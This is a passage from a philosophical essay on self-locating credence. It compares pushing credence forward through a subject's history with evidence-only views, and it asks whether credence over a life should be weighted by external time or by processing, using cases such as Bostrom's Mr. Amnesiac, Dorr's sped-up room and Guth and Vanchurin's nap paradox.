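The fractions describe how confident the successors should be about which of them they are, before they get any evidence on the question. They aren't chances or anyone's degrees of belief about what will happen. Schwarz thinks an even split is plausible for the two moons, but allows that other cases may call for an uneven one and that there may not always be a single right answer. The order of the subject's history doesn't settle which split is right.

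Splitting the credence avoids a problem that affects some rival rules. Suppose an operator saves a program and will either run the file on both Monday and Tuesday, or run it on only one of those days, chosen at random. The program gives "both days" a credence of one half. When it resumes, it learns that it is Monday. On some accounts, we first update its beliefs about the world as a whole, using only the information that the world contains a Monday run. This rules out the worlds with only a Tuesday run, so its credence in "both days" rises to

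0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3.

But the program's confidence that there are two runs would have risen to two thirds on Tuesday too, so it would know in advance that its confidence would rise whatever it found out. Schwarz raises this objection using the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens on some branch of the universe. People who updated this way would become more confident in the interpretation after every measurement, whatever the result.

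If we push and split evenly, the program gives 1/4 to each of four possibilities: it runs on both days and today is Monday, it runs on both days and today is Tuesday, it runs only on Monday, and it runs only on Tuesday. Learning that today is Monday rules out the second and fourth, so its credence that it runs on both days stays at 1/2.

Under Schwarz's own rule, however, the man on the moon called Monday raises his credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3 when he learns where he is, because half of his credence in tails was in being on the other moon. Schwarz notes that this would be so even if the man had yet to toss the coin himself, so he would be two-thirds confident that a fair coin he was about to toss would land heads. Schwarz accepts this odd result, but it is a significant drawback of his rule.

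Histories can also merge, as when a program combines the results of two processors that have been working separately. Meacham suggests mixing the credences of the two earlier states. Schwarz objects that this can waste information. Suppose one processor's evidence shows that the caller is either Ann or Beth, and the other's shows that the caller isn't Ann. The combined state should give Beth a credence of 1, but an average of the two states might give her less. Schwarz sets merging aside, so the pushing rule doesn't yet cover programs that routinely work in parallel.

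### Does the past matter at all?

Many philosophers would reject both pulling and pushing because they think that rational credence depends only on present evidence. On one version of this view, each person has a prior, which we can write as U, that describes how strongly any body of evidence supports any proposition. Credence at time t is then

Cr_t(A) = U(A | E_t),

where E_t is all the evidence the person has at t. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, describes several proposals to replace conditionalization with a rule of this type, partly because of the trouble with self-locating beliefs. Nothing needs to be shifted, because U never changes. A woman believes on Monday that it is Monday because her evidence then supports it, including her memory of going to bed on Sunday.

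On this view, personal time affects what someone should believe only through the traces it leaves, such as memories. The coma patient still ends up 90 percent confident that her coma lasted a week if she remembers what she thought before it and why. *Person moments make sense of anthropics* defends a similar position, and argues that Arntzenius's cases don't require any change of belief except conditionalizing on evidence.

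In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz doubts that he and Meacham have convinced anyone of their rule. He says this is because most philosophers don't accept norms on how beliefs should change over time. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, attributes versions of this view to Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss. One of their worries is that a person may not have access to her earlier credences. Even if she does, it is unclear why she should give them more weight than those of other people she trusts equally.

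Schwarz replies that this misunderstands the norms. They apply to the process by which one of a person's states turns into the next, and that process can work well or badly whether or not she can remember where it started. Following them doesn't require her to look up her old credences and adopt a revised version. He asks us to imagine a creature made by joining one-second segments of different rational people in random order. Each segment is as rational as the person it came from, but we wouldn't recognize the whole as a rational agent.

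In ordinary life the two views rarely differ, because people's memories preserve most of what they have learned. They differ when subjects with different histories have the same present evidence. Suppose a woman builds an exact duplicate of her brain in a vat and activates it on Friday. The duplicate has the same apparent memories and experiences as her. If her evidence doesn't favor either location, the evidence-only view implies that she should become unsure whether she is the brain in the vat, and so whether she ever went to school. Schwarz thinks she should stay confident that she isn't the brain in the vat, since nothing that happened during the week surprised her.

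He adds that she could otherwise lose money predictably. On Monday she would pay 90 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if she once went to school, and on Saturday, having become unsure, she would sell it back for 60 cents. She could also deceive herself on purpose. If she feared that a lump in her neck was cancer, she could have someone make a hundred duplicates of her with harmless lumps, and then become confident that hers was harmless.

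These objections are strong, but they assume that the duplicate isn't one of her epistemic successors. If someone makes it by copying her brain, its beliefs come from hers. Schwarz admits that the assumption isn't obvious, and he suggests changing the story so that the builders randomly alter copies of somebody else's brain until one happens to match hers. This resembles Lewis's story of Sam and Fred, where two lives fit together perfectly but the later part doesn't causally depend on the earlier. The epistemic successor relation needs the same kind of causal requirement as personal time. It doesn't need personal identity, since Schwarz counts both products of a fork as successors even if neither is the original person.

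The disagreement remains when everyone involved is clearly a successor. Schwarz describes a gamble in which you and your friend Pedro go to sleep and someone tosses a coin with a 99 percent chance of landing heads. On heads, a machine divides Pedro into 99 copies and leaves you as you are. On tails, it divides you into 99 copies and leaves Pedro as he is. The resulting hundred people wake up in separate rooms. When you wake up, you can tell that you aren't a copy of Pedro.

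If you push your credences forward, you remain 99 percent confident of heads, because the 1 percent you gave to tails is divided among your 99 successors. On the evidence-only view, with equal credence for each room, you should weight each outcome by the fraction of rooms occupied by someone with your memories, which is 1 in 100 on heads and 99 in 100 on tails. Heads and tails are then equally likely, since 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99.

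Schwarz counts this fall from 99 to 50 percent against the evidence-only view, because you have learned nothing you didn't expect. But suppose a hundred people each went through the gamble, and the coin landed heads 99 times and tails once. Then 99 people would wake up undivided after heads, and another 99 would wake up as copies after tails. If all of them were certain of heads, half would be wrong. Yet for 99 of the hundred people who went to sleep, the coin landed heads. Pushing matches the frequencies among the people who went to sleep, and the evidence-only view matches those among the people who woke up.

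## Should credence be spread over external time or over processing?

An update rule determines how credences change from one moment to the next, but not how to divide them among the moments of a subject's life when the subject has no idea which moment is present.

### Sampling from a life

In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom calls a brief segment of an observer's life an observer-moment. His strong self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as though your current observer-moment were a random draw from a reference class, which is the set of observer-moments you count as comparable to it.

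Bostrom's example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends his whole life in two rooms, two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2. He soon forgets things, but posters in both rooms explain the setup. If we divide his life into observer-moments of equal length, twice as many fall in Room 1, so at every point he should have a credence of 2/3 that he is in Room 1. It makes no difference whether an observer-moment lasts five seconds or five minutes. Bostrom gives the same answer for two people who can't tell which of them they are, if one spends two hours in Room 1 and the other spends one hour in Room 2.

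We need a measure of time to say which observer-moments are equally long. Bostrom suggests using subjective time, by which he means "the actual amount of cognition and experience", not how long the subject thinks an interval lasted. If two computers run similar minds, the faster one produces more observer-moments per second. Bostrom adds that nothing in the rest of his discussion depends on this idea. That is true of his Mr. Amnesiac case, because Mr. Amnesiac thinks at the same speed in both rooms.

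Suppose instead that Mr. Amnesiac is a program, and that the computer in Room 2 runs him ten times faster than the one in Room 1.

| What we spread credence over | Room 1 | Room 2 | Credence in Room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External time | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2/3 |
| Processing (in hours at Room 1's speed) | 2 hours | 10 hours | 2/12 = 1/6 |

If Room 2 runs him r times faster, spreading credence over external time still gives 2/3, while spreading it over processing gives 2/(2 + r). "Ten times as much processing" has a clear meaning here only because the same program runs in both rooms. For two different programs, the comparison would depend on what we count as a step.

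In a footnote, Bostrom raises two further questions about his suggestion but doesn't answer them. If the amount of thinking matters more than the time on the clock, should we sample thoughts instead of segments of time? And should clear, focused moments then get more weight than muddled ones? If so, people should expect to find themselves thinking clearly.

### Betting on the room

Bostrom supports his answers with bets. If someone offers the observers a bet every five minutes, we can work out the odds at which their combined gains and losses come to zero. In the version with two speeds, those odds depend on whose time we use to measure the five minutes.

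Suppose each bet is a ticket that pays a dollar if Mr. Amnesiac is in Room 1. If the offers come every five minutes by the wall clock, he gets 24 in Room 1 and 12 in Room 2. He buys 36 tickets and 24 pay, so he breaks even at a price of 24/36, or 2/3 of a dollar. If the offers come every five subjective minutes, he gets 24 in Room 1 and 120 in Room 2, so he breaks even at 24/144, or 1/6. If he gets a single offer in each room, the break-even price is 1/2.

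Mr. Amnesiac can accept all three prices however he spreads his credence, even though each schedule seems to support a different credence. This is because receiving an offer is evidence about where he is. If he spreads his credence over processing, his odds on Room 1 start at 1 to 5. Offers timed by the wall clock are ten times as frequent per unit of processing in Room 1 as in Room 2, so getting one should raise his odds tenfold, to 2 to 1, a credence of 2/3. If he spreads his credence over external time, his odds start at 2 to 1. Offers timed by his own processing are ten times as frequent per hour in Room 2 as in Room 1, so getting one should lower his odds to 1 to 5.

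So people who disagree about how to spread credence will still pay the same price for every ticket. They disagree about what he should believe between offers, when he has nothing to buy.

### When the clock reads five

A case without amnesia gives a better argument for spreading credence over processing. Dorr (2008), in *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief*, imagines that you will spend six seconds in a room with a digital clock. During either the first second or the last, a field will make every physical process in the room run five times faster. You can't detect the field, because your thoughts and the clock speed up together. Either way, the clock counts ten seconds while you are there.

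Suppose you think the two possibilities equally likely and spread your credence in each evenly over the six external seconds. If the field is on at the start, the clock takes one external second to get through the readings 0 to 4. If the field is on at the end, it takes five. So while the clock shows any of these readings, your credence that the field was on at the start should be

(1/6) / (1/6 + 5/6) = 1/6.

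For the readings 5 to 9 the durations are reversed, and your credence should be 5/6. When the clock changed from 4 to 5, you would suddenly become much more confident that the field had been on at the start. Dorr calls this absurd. You already knew that the clock would reach 5 and would seem to do so at the usual speed.

Dorr's solution is to measure time in units of Lewis's personal time. Readings 0 to 4 then take up five of the ten units whenever the field is on, as do readings 5 to 9, so your credence stays at 1/2. The pushing rule gives the same result, since it doesn't depend on how long each step takes outside the room.

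This is a strong argument against spreading credence over external time. But the field speeds up atoms as well as thoughts, so the case doesn't show which of the two we should count when only one changes speed.

Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, propose a general rule for worlds whose observers live for a finite total time. Let H be a hypothesis about what the world is like, and F any property an observer might have. Then, before you take account of any evidence,

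Cr(I am F, given H) = the expected value, given H, of (total time observers spend being F) / (total time observers exist).

For the original Mr. Amnesiac, the fraction for being in Room 1 is 2/3. Dorr and Arntzenius leave open whether "time" here means proper time, psychological time, or some measure of how complex the changes in an observer's physical state are.

The choice can affect beliefs about the world as well as beliefs about one's place in it. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Room 2 runs Mr. Amnesiac at normal speed or ten times faster, and he then learns that he is in Room 1. If we use external time, this is no evidence about the coin, because Room 1 takes up 2/3 of his life either way. If we use processing, Room 1 takes up 2/3 of his life at normal speed and 1/6 at the higher speed, so his credence in normal speed should rise to

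(2/3) / (2/3 + 1/6) = 4/5.

This holds even if nobody has tossed the coin yet, which is as odd as the result Schwarz accepts for the man on the moon called Monday. But spreading credence over external time leads to the same trouble if the coin determines whether he stays in Room 2 for one hour or ten. The trouble comes from comparing the present moment with a whole life of uncertain length, not from measuring that life by processing.

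Bostrom can avoid problems like this by letting the reference class vary from one observer-moment to another. Once Mr. Amnesiac knows he is in Room 1, he could include in his reference class only moments at which he knows this. All of those moments are in Room 1 however the coin lands, so his credence stays at 1/2.

### Slow runs are easier to find

A proposal by Wei Dai has the opposite effect to Bostrom's. Finney (2005) explains it in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure* and argues that it gives slow computations more weight.

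The proposal assumes that a program generates each possible universe, and that universes with short programs count for more. If the shortest program for a universe is n bits long, the universe has a weight of about 1/2ⁿ, roughly the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A further program then takes the universe as input and prints out one observer-moment. Finney's example of an observer-moment is the pattern of activity in a man's brain as he eats chocolate ice cream and listens to Beethoven's Fifth on his thirtieth birthday. If this interpreting program is m bits long, the universe contributes

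1/2^(n + m)

to the weight of that observer-moment. We add up the contributions from every universe that contains it.

Trivial universes get little weight because of the interpreting program they require. A short program that counts upward from 1 forever eventually prints a number that encodes any given experience. It gets almost no weight because, as with the clock discussed earlier, the interpreting program would have to contain the whole experience. Finney estimates that in a universe like ours, m could be under 1,000, with about 300 bits to locate a region the size of a brain. A description of the experience itself would take gigabytes.

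The interpreting program has to specify when the observer-moment happens as well as where. Picking out an interval of length d from a history of length T takes about log₂(T/d) bits. If a computer runs a mind 1,024 times more slowly, each observer-moment lasts 1,024 times as long, and the program needs log₂ 1,024 = 10 fewer bits to find it. The weight of the observer-moment therefore increases by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This is an estimate, because program lengths depend on the programming language, and some dates take fewer bits to specify than others.

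Dai's original message, from 1999, was about size and number. If the memory elements storing a mind's state were twice as large, the state would be easier to find and so would weigh more, and if two computers ran the same mind, its weight would double. Finney added the point about speed, which he described as size in time. He tentatively accepted the unwelcome consequence that people who upload themselves to very fast and very small computers might lose most of their weight. Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, asked whether these people would get severe headaches or turn transparent like ghosts. Finney answered that losing 90 percent of their weight would be, subjectively, like doing something with a 90 percent chance of killing them. Papaioannou replied that they wouldn't notice anything as long as one copy remained.

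On Finney's theory, his comparison is right about single observer-moments, but it can mislead about a life. A mind that runs 1,024 times faster for a year has 1,024 times as many observer-moments in that year, each with 1/1,024 of the weight, so its total weight is unchanged. Running faster reduces the upload's total weight only if the upload also stops sooner by the calendar. More generally, an observer-moment's weight is proportional to its external duration, and so is the weight of a stretch of life. In the fast version of Room 2, Mr. Amnesiac has ten times as many observer-moments per hour, each with a tenth of the weight, so his credence in Room 1 is again 2/3. Finney's theory therefore treats speed the same way as spreading credence over external time does, but unlike that approach, it also gives extra weight to large computers.

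*Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* describes a similar measure, on which the weight of a simulation depends on how hard it is to specify the causal relationships that make up its thoughts. The weight therefore depends partly on what the mind runs on, which the post presents as an advantage. If we split a computer that is two atoms thick into two, the number of copies doubles, but each is harder to specify, and at least in some circumstances the two effects cancel. Bostrom's question about when a pair of insulated wires becomes two minds then matters less, because the total weight needn't jump.

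Finney also admits a serious difficulty. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe has so many branches that the interpreting program would need more bits to locate an observer-moment than to write it out in full, so the universe would contribute almost nothing to our experiences.

Someone who weights computations by when they happen can reach another answer. In *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, a forum post, a person inside a simulation gets the computer to pause it and calculate the billionth digit of π. The simulation then resumes at normal speed if the digit is even, or a trillion times more slowly if it is odd. The post favors a measure that gives later steps of the computer less weight, perhaps in proportion to 1/n² for step n. On that measure, the person who finds himself still existing has some evidence that the digit is even. Finney's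 weights would support the opposite conclusion, since each moment of the slowed run would count about a trillion times as much. If we count processing, and the simulation gets through the same steps either way, the person learns nothing about π, which seems right.

### Equal credence for infinitely many moments

A simpler rule would be to give every center in a world the same credence. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a draft from 2026, call this principle Center Indifference. If c₁ and c₂ are centers in the same world, then

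Pr(c₁) = Pr(c₂),

where Pr is the credence that would be rational before any evidence. The draft is mainly about whether we should instead give less credence to centers whose occupants are massively deceived, and it considers only worlds with finitely many centers. Dogramaci and colleagues admit that this is an extreme idealization, because each person plausibly has infinitely many time slices.

If we idealize Mr. Amnesiac's life as containing infinitely many moments, Center Indifference doesn't settle whether to spread credence over external time or over processing. The moments can't all have the same positive credence, because the total would be infinite, so each must get zero. But credence can still be spread over the life in different ways. Spread over external time, it has a density of 1/3 per hour in both rooms. Spread over processing, it has a density of 1/12 per hour in Room 1 and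 10/12 per hour in Room 2. Both distributions satisfy Center Indifference because they give every moment zero, but the first gives Room 1 a credence of 2/3 and the second gives it 1/6.

To choose between the rooms, we need a measure, which is a rule for how large a set of moments is. We can measure a set by external time or by processing. Counting moments doesn't help, because we can pair the moments in one room one to one with those in the other.

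A digital computer takes finitely many steps, so if there is one center for each step, Center Indifference supports spreading credence over processing. But the computer stays in each state for a stretch of external time, which contains infinitely many instants. If centers are pairs of a subject and an external time, there are still infinitely many centers, and the problem remains.

Dogramaci and colleagues mention a weaker principle, close to one that the philosopher David Builes prefers, which requires equal credence only for centers at the same time. It doesn't affect Mr. Amnesiac, who is never in both rooms at once, but it applies if two people occupy the rooms simultaneously. Each person has one center at any external time, so someone who knew the time but not which of the two they were would give each room a credence of 1/2, even if the person in Room 2 thought ten times faster. The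 weaker principle favors external time here because it compares only centers that share an external time.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, use a similar indifference to test theories in cosmology. They argue that you should make predictions as if your observer-instant, a pair consisting of an observer and an exact time, were chosen uniformly at random from all those in the same subjective state. An observer's subjective state is the set of things she believes about herself and her surroundings.

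In their example, a theory gives universe U₁ a probability of 1/3 and universe U₂ a probability of 2/3. U₁ contains one observer-instant in your subjective state, and that observer will have a heart attack within a day. U₂ contains two, and one of those observers will have a heart attack. Weighting each universe by its number of observer-instants, the probability that you will have one is

(1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 3/5.

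This treats each observer as being in the state for one instant. Suppose instead that each is in it for a while, and that the observer in U₁ thinks four times more slowly than the others, so the state lasts four times as long. If we measure the set of observer-instants by external time, her contribution is four times as large, and the probability rises to

(1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 2) = 3/4.

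If we count each occurrence of the state once, however long it lasts, the probability remains 3/5. Azhar and colleagues set aside the problem of measures in infinite universes and consider only universes of finite size and duration. But even a finite life contains infinitely many instants, so a uniform distribution over them also requires a measure.

### Two sleepers in an endless universe

An infinite external history causes further trouble for spreading credence evenly over external time. If every century gets the same positive credence, the credences can't add up to one. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* suggests a bell-shaped distribution around some chosen time, but that makes some centuries more likely than others.

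Cosmologists have the same problem with eternal inflation, the theory that space expands forever and keeps producing new regions like the one we observe. Everything that can happen happens infinitely many times, so it isn't obvious what it means for one kind of event to be more common than another. One solution is to count the events of each kind before a cutoff time and find the limit of their ratio as the cutoff moves later.

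Guth and Vanchurin show in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) that this has a strange consequence for sleepers. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two people will nap for a minute and which for an hour. One of them wakes without knowing how long he slept. It seems obvious that he should be 50 percent confident his nap was short.

Now suppose that people carry out this experiment throughout the expanding universe, and that the universe and the number of experiments both grow by a factor of Z every 59 minutes. Short nappers who have woken before the cutoff began the experiment at least a minute before it, while long nappers who have woken began at least an hour before it, so there are Z times as many short nappers. Moving the cutoff later doesn't change this ratio, so the sleeper's credence in a short nap should be Z/(Z + 1),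 or 90 percent if Z is 9.

Suppose he then goes back to sleep without learning how long his nap was, and the experimenter wakes him just over an hour after the coin toss. Everyone waking for the second time is in an experiment that began just over an hour earlier, so there are equally many of each kind, and his credence returns to 50 percent. He has learned nothing about the coin at any stage.

Measuring observer-moments by processing wouldn't remove the bias, because the moment of waking involves the same processing after either nap. The bias comes from using external time to decide whom to count. We could instead take every experiment that begins before the cutoff and follow both people until they wake, even if one wakes after the cutoff. The two kinds of awakening would then be equally common. Like the pushing rule, this method follows each person's own history and leaves the sleeper's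 credence at 50 percent.

Raphael Bousso and three colleagues interpret the bias differently in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010). They argue that half of the people who fall asleep take short naps, but most of the people who wake have taken short naps, which is possible only if some people never wake. On their view, the cutoff is a real event at which time ends. A sleeper who wakes learns that time hasn't ended yet, which was more likely if his nap was short.

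Guth and Vanchurin reply that this reasoning works for finite groups but not for infinite ones. If we list the whole numbers in the usual order, the fraction of even numbers approaches one half. If we instead put two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ...), every number still appears exactly once, but the fraction approaches one third. Similarly, people who wake sooner come earlier in a list ordered by time of waking, even though everyone wakes eventually. Guth and Vanchurin call this time-delay bias.

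Dorr gives an example that contrasts order in space with order within a life. Along the infinite Yellow Brick Road, every third house is red, and nobody can see the color of their own house. Every night, someone moves the residents so that each spends every second day in a red house. You should be 1/3 confident that your house is red if you spread your credence over the houses on the road, but 1/2 confident if you spread it over the days of your life. These fractions can differ only because there are infinitely many residents.

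Guth and Vanchurin also consider bets, and the schedule matters, as it did for Mr. Amnesiac. If everyone settles their bets on waking, they break even overall at odds of Z to 1 in favor of a short nap, but if everyone settles just over an hour after the toss, they break even at equal odds. The cutoff method is therefore consistent, but Guth and Vanchurin don't claim the sleeper ought to use it. *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) presents the paradox as an argument against every measure based on a geometric cutoff, because the intuitive answer is clearly 50 percent. That seems the better response for a theory of belief, since consistency is a weak reason to accept a method that lets a sleeper infer the length of his nap from the growth of distant parts of the universe.

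Even someone who accepts a cutoff has to choose which external time to use. Guth and Vanchurin explain that with proper time, the universe might grow by a large factor every 10⁻³⁸ seconds. We should then expect to find ourselves in a much younger and hotter region than we do, which they think rules out the measure. With scale-factor time, which follows the expansion of space, the corresponding period is billions of years, and the effect on an hour's nap would be far too small to detect.

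### Must there be a right answer?

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that for many questions of this kind, no assignment of credences is rationally compelling. Her argument depends on a distinction between two sorts of uncertainty. If a woman wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is, her uncertainty is what Adlam calls superficially self-locating. In each possible world she wakes once that morning, at a time her body determines. Her question is therefore about an ordinary physical fact, and evidence about how long people sleep can help her answer it.

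In cases of pure self-locating uncertainty, all the centers belong to the same world and the subject's experience is the same at each. The physical facts are settled, and the only open question is which center is the subject's own. Adlam points out that no process places the subject at one center instead of another, so there is nothing for the credences to track.

Adlam argues that bets can't settle the question, because the best odds depend on whose winnings we add up. Adapting an idea of David Albert's, she imagines five copies of a woman, randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. While unconscious, each is fed in proportion to her number, so their weights end up very different. On waking, each bets on which number she has. If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, since two of them will be right, but if they care about winnings in proportion to body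 mass, they should all bet on 10. Adlam concludes that credences in such cases work as a "caring measure" of how much the subject cares about each possible winner. She says the same applies to different moments of one person's life, so Mr. Amnesiac can rationally value winnings equally per hour on the wall clock or equally per hour of thinking.

Adlam also denies that we can appeal to indifference. If someone drops a needle on a wooden floor, the probability that it crosses a crack depends on whether we treat all angles as equally likely or all vertical distances between its ends. We can settle this for a real needle by looking at how people drop it, but pure self-location involves no such process. Builes replies that Center Indifference is already specific, because it tells us to be indifferent between individual centers. Adlam answers that a rule giving every face of a die the same probability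 would be just as specific, but wrong for a loaded die. Mr. Amnesiac's case further weakens Builes's reply, because equal credence for individual centers doesn't settle how much credence a continuous hour should get.

If Adlam is right, the choice of clock needn't affect beliefs about the world. She suggests we can first settle our credences in possible worlds and then divide each world's share among its centers as we like. Someone who did this in Dorr's room would remain 50 percent confident that the field was on at the start, whatever the clock read.

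Her argument is persuasive for experiences that are exactly alike, but it covers less of ordinary life than it may seem to. Suppose Mr. Amnesiac's program produces a thought about a giraffe exactly once, and is equally likely to do so at any step. Whether the thought occurs in Room 1 is an ordinary question about the world. Adlam treats a similar case, in which only one of two copies wakes with sore eyes, as superficially self-locating. Room 1 contains two of the twelve units of processing, so an outsider should have credence 1/6 that the giraffe thought occurs there. Mr. Amnesiac can use the same figure when he finds himself thinking about a giraffe. The thought would last ten times as long in Room 1, but that doesn't make it more likely to have occurred there.

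If the program has exactly the same thought once in each room, the outsider has no uncertainty left that the program could adopt as its own. Counting occurrences of the thought gives Room 1 a credence of 1/2, and counting external time gives it 10/11. On Adlam's view, the program may choose either credence.
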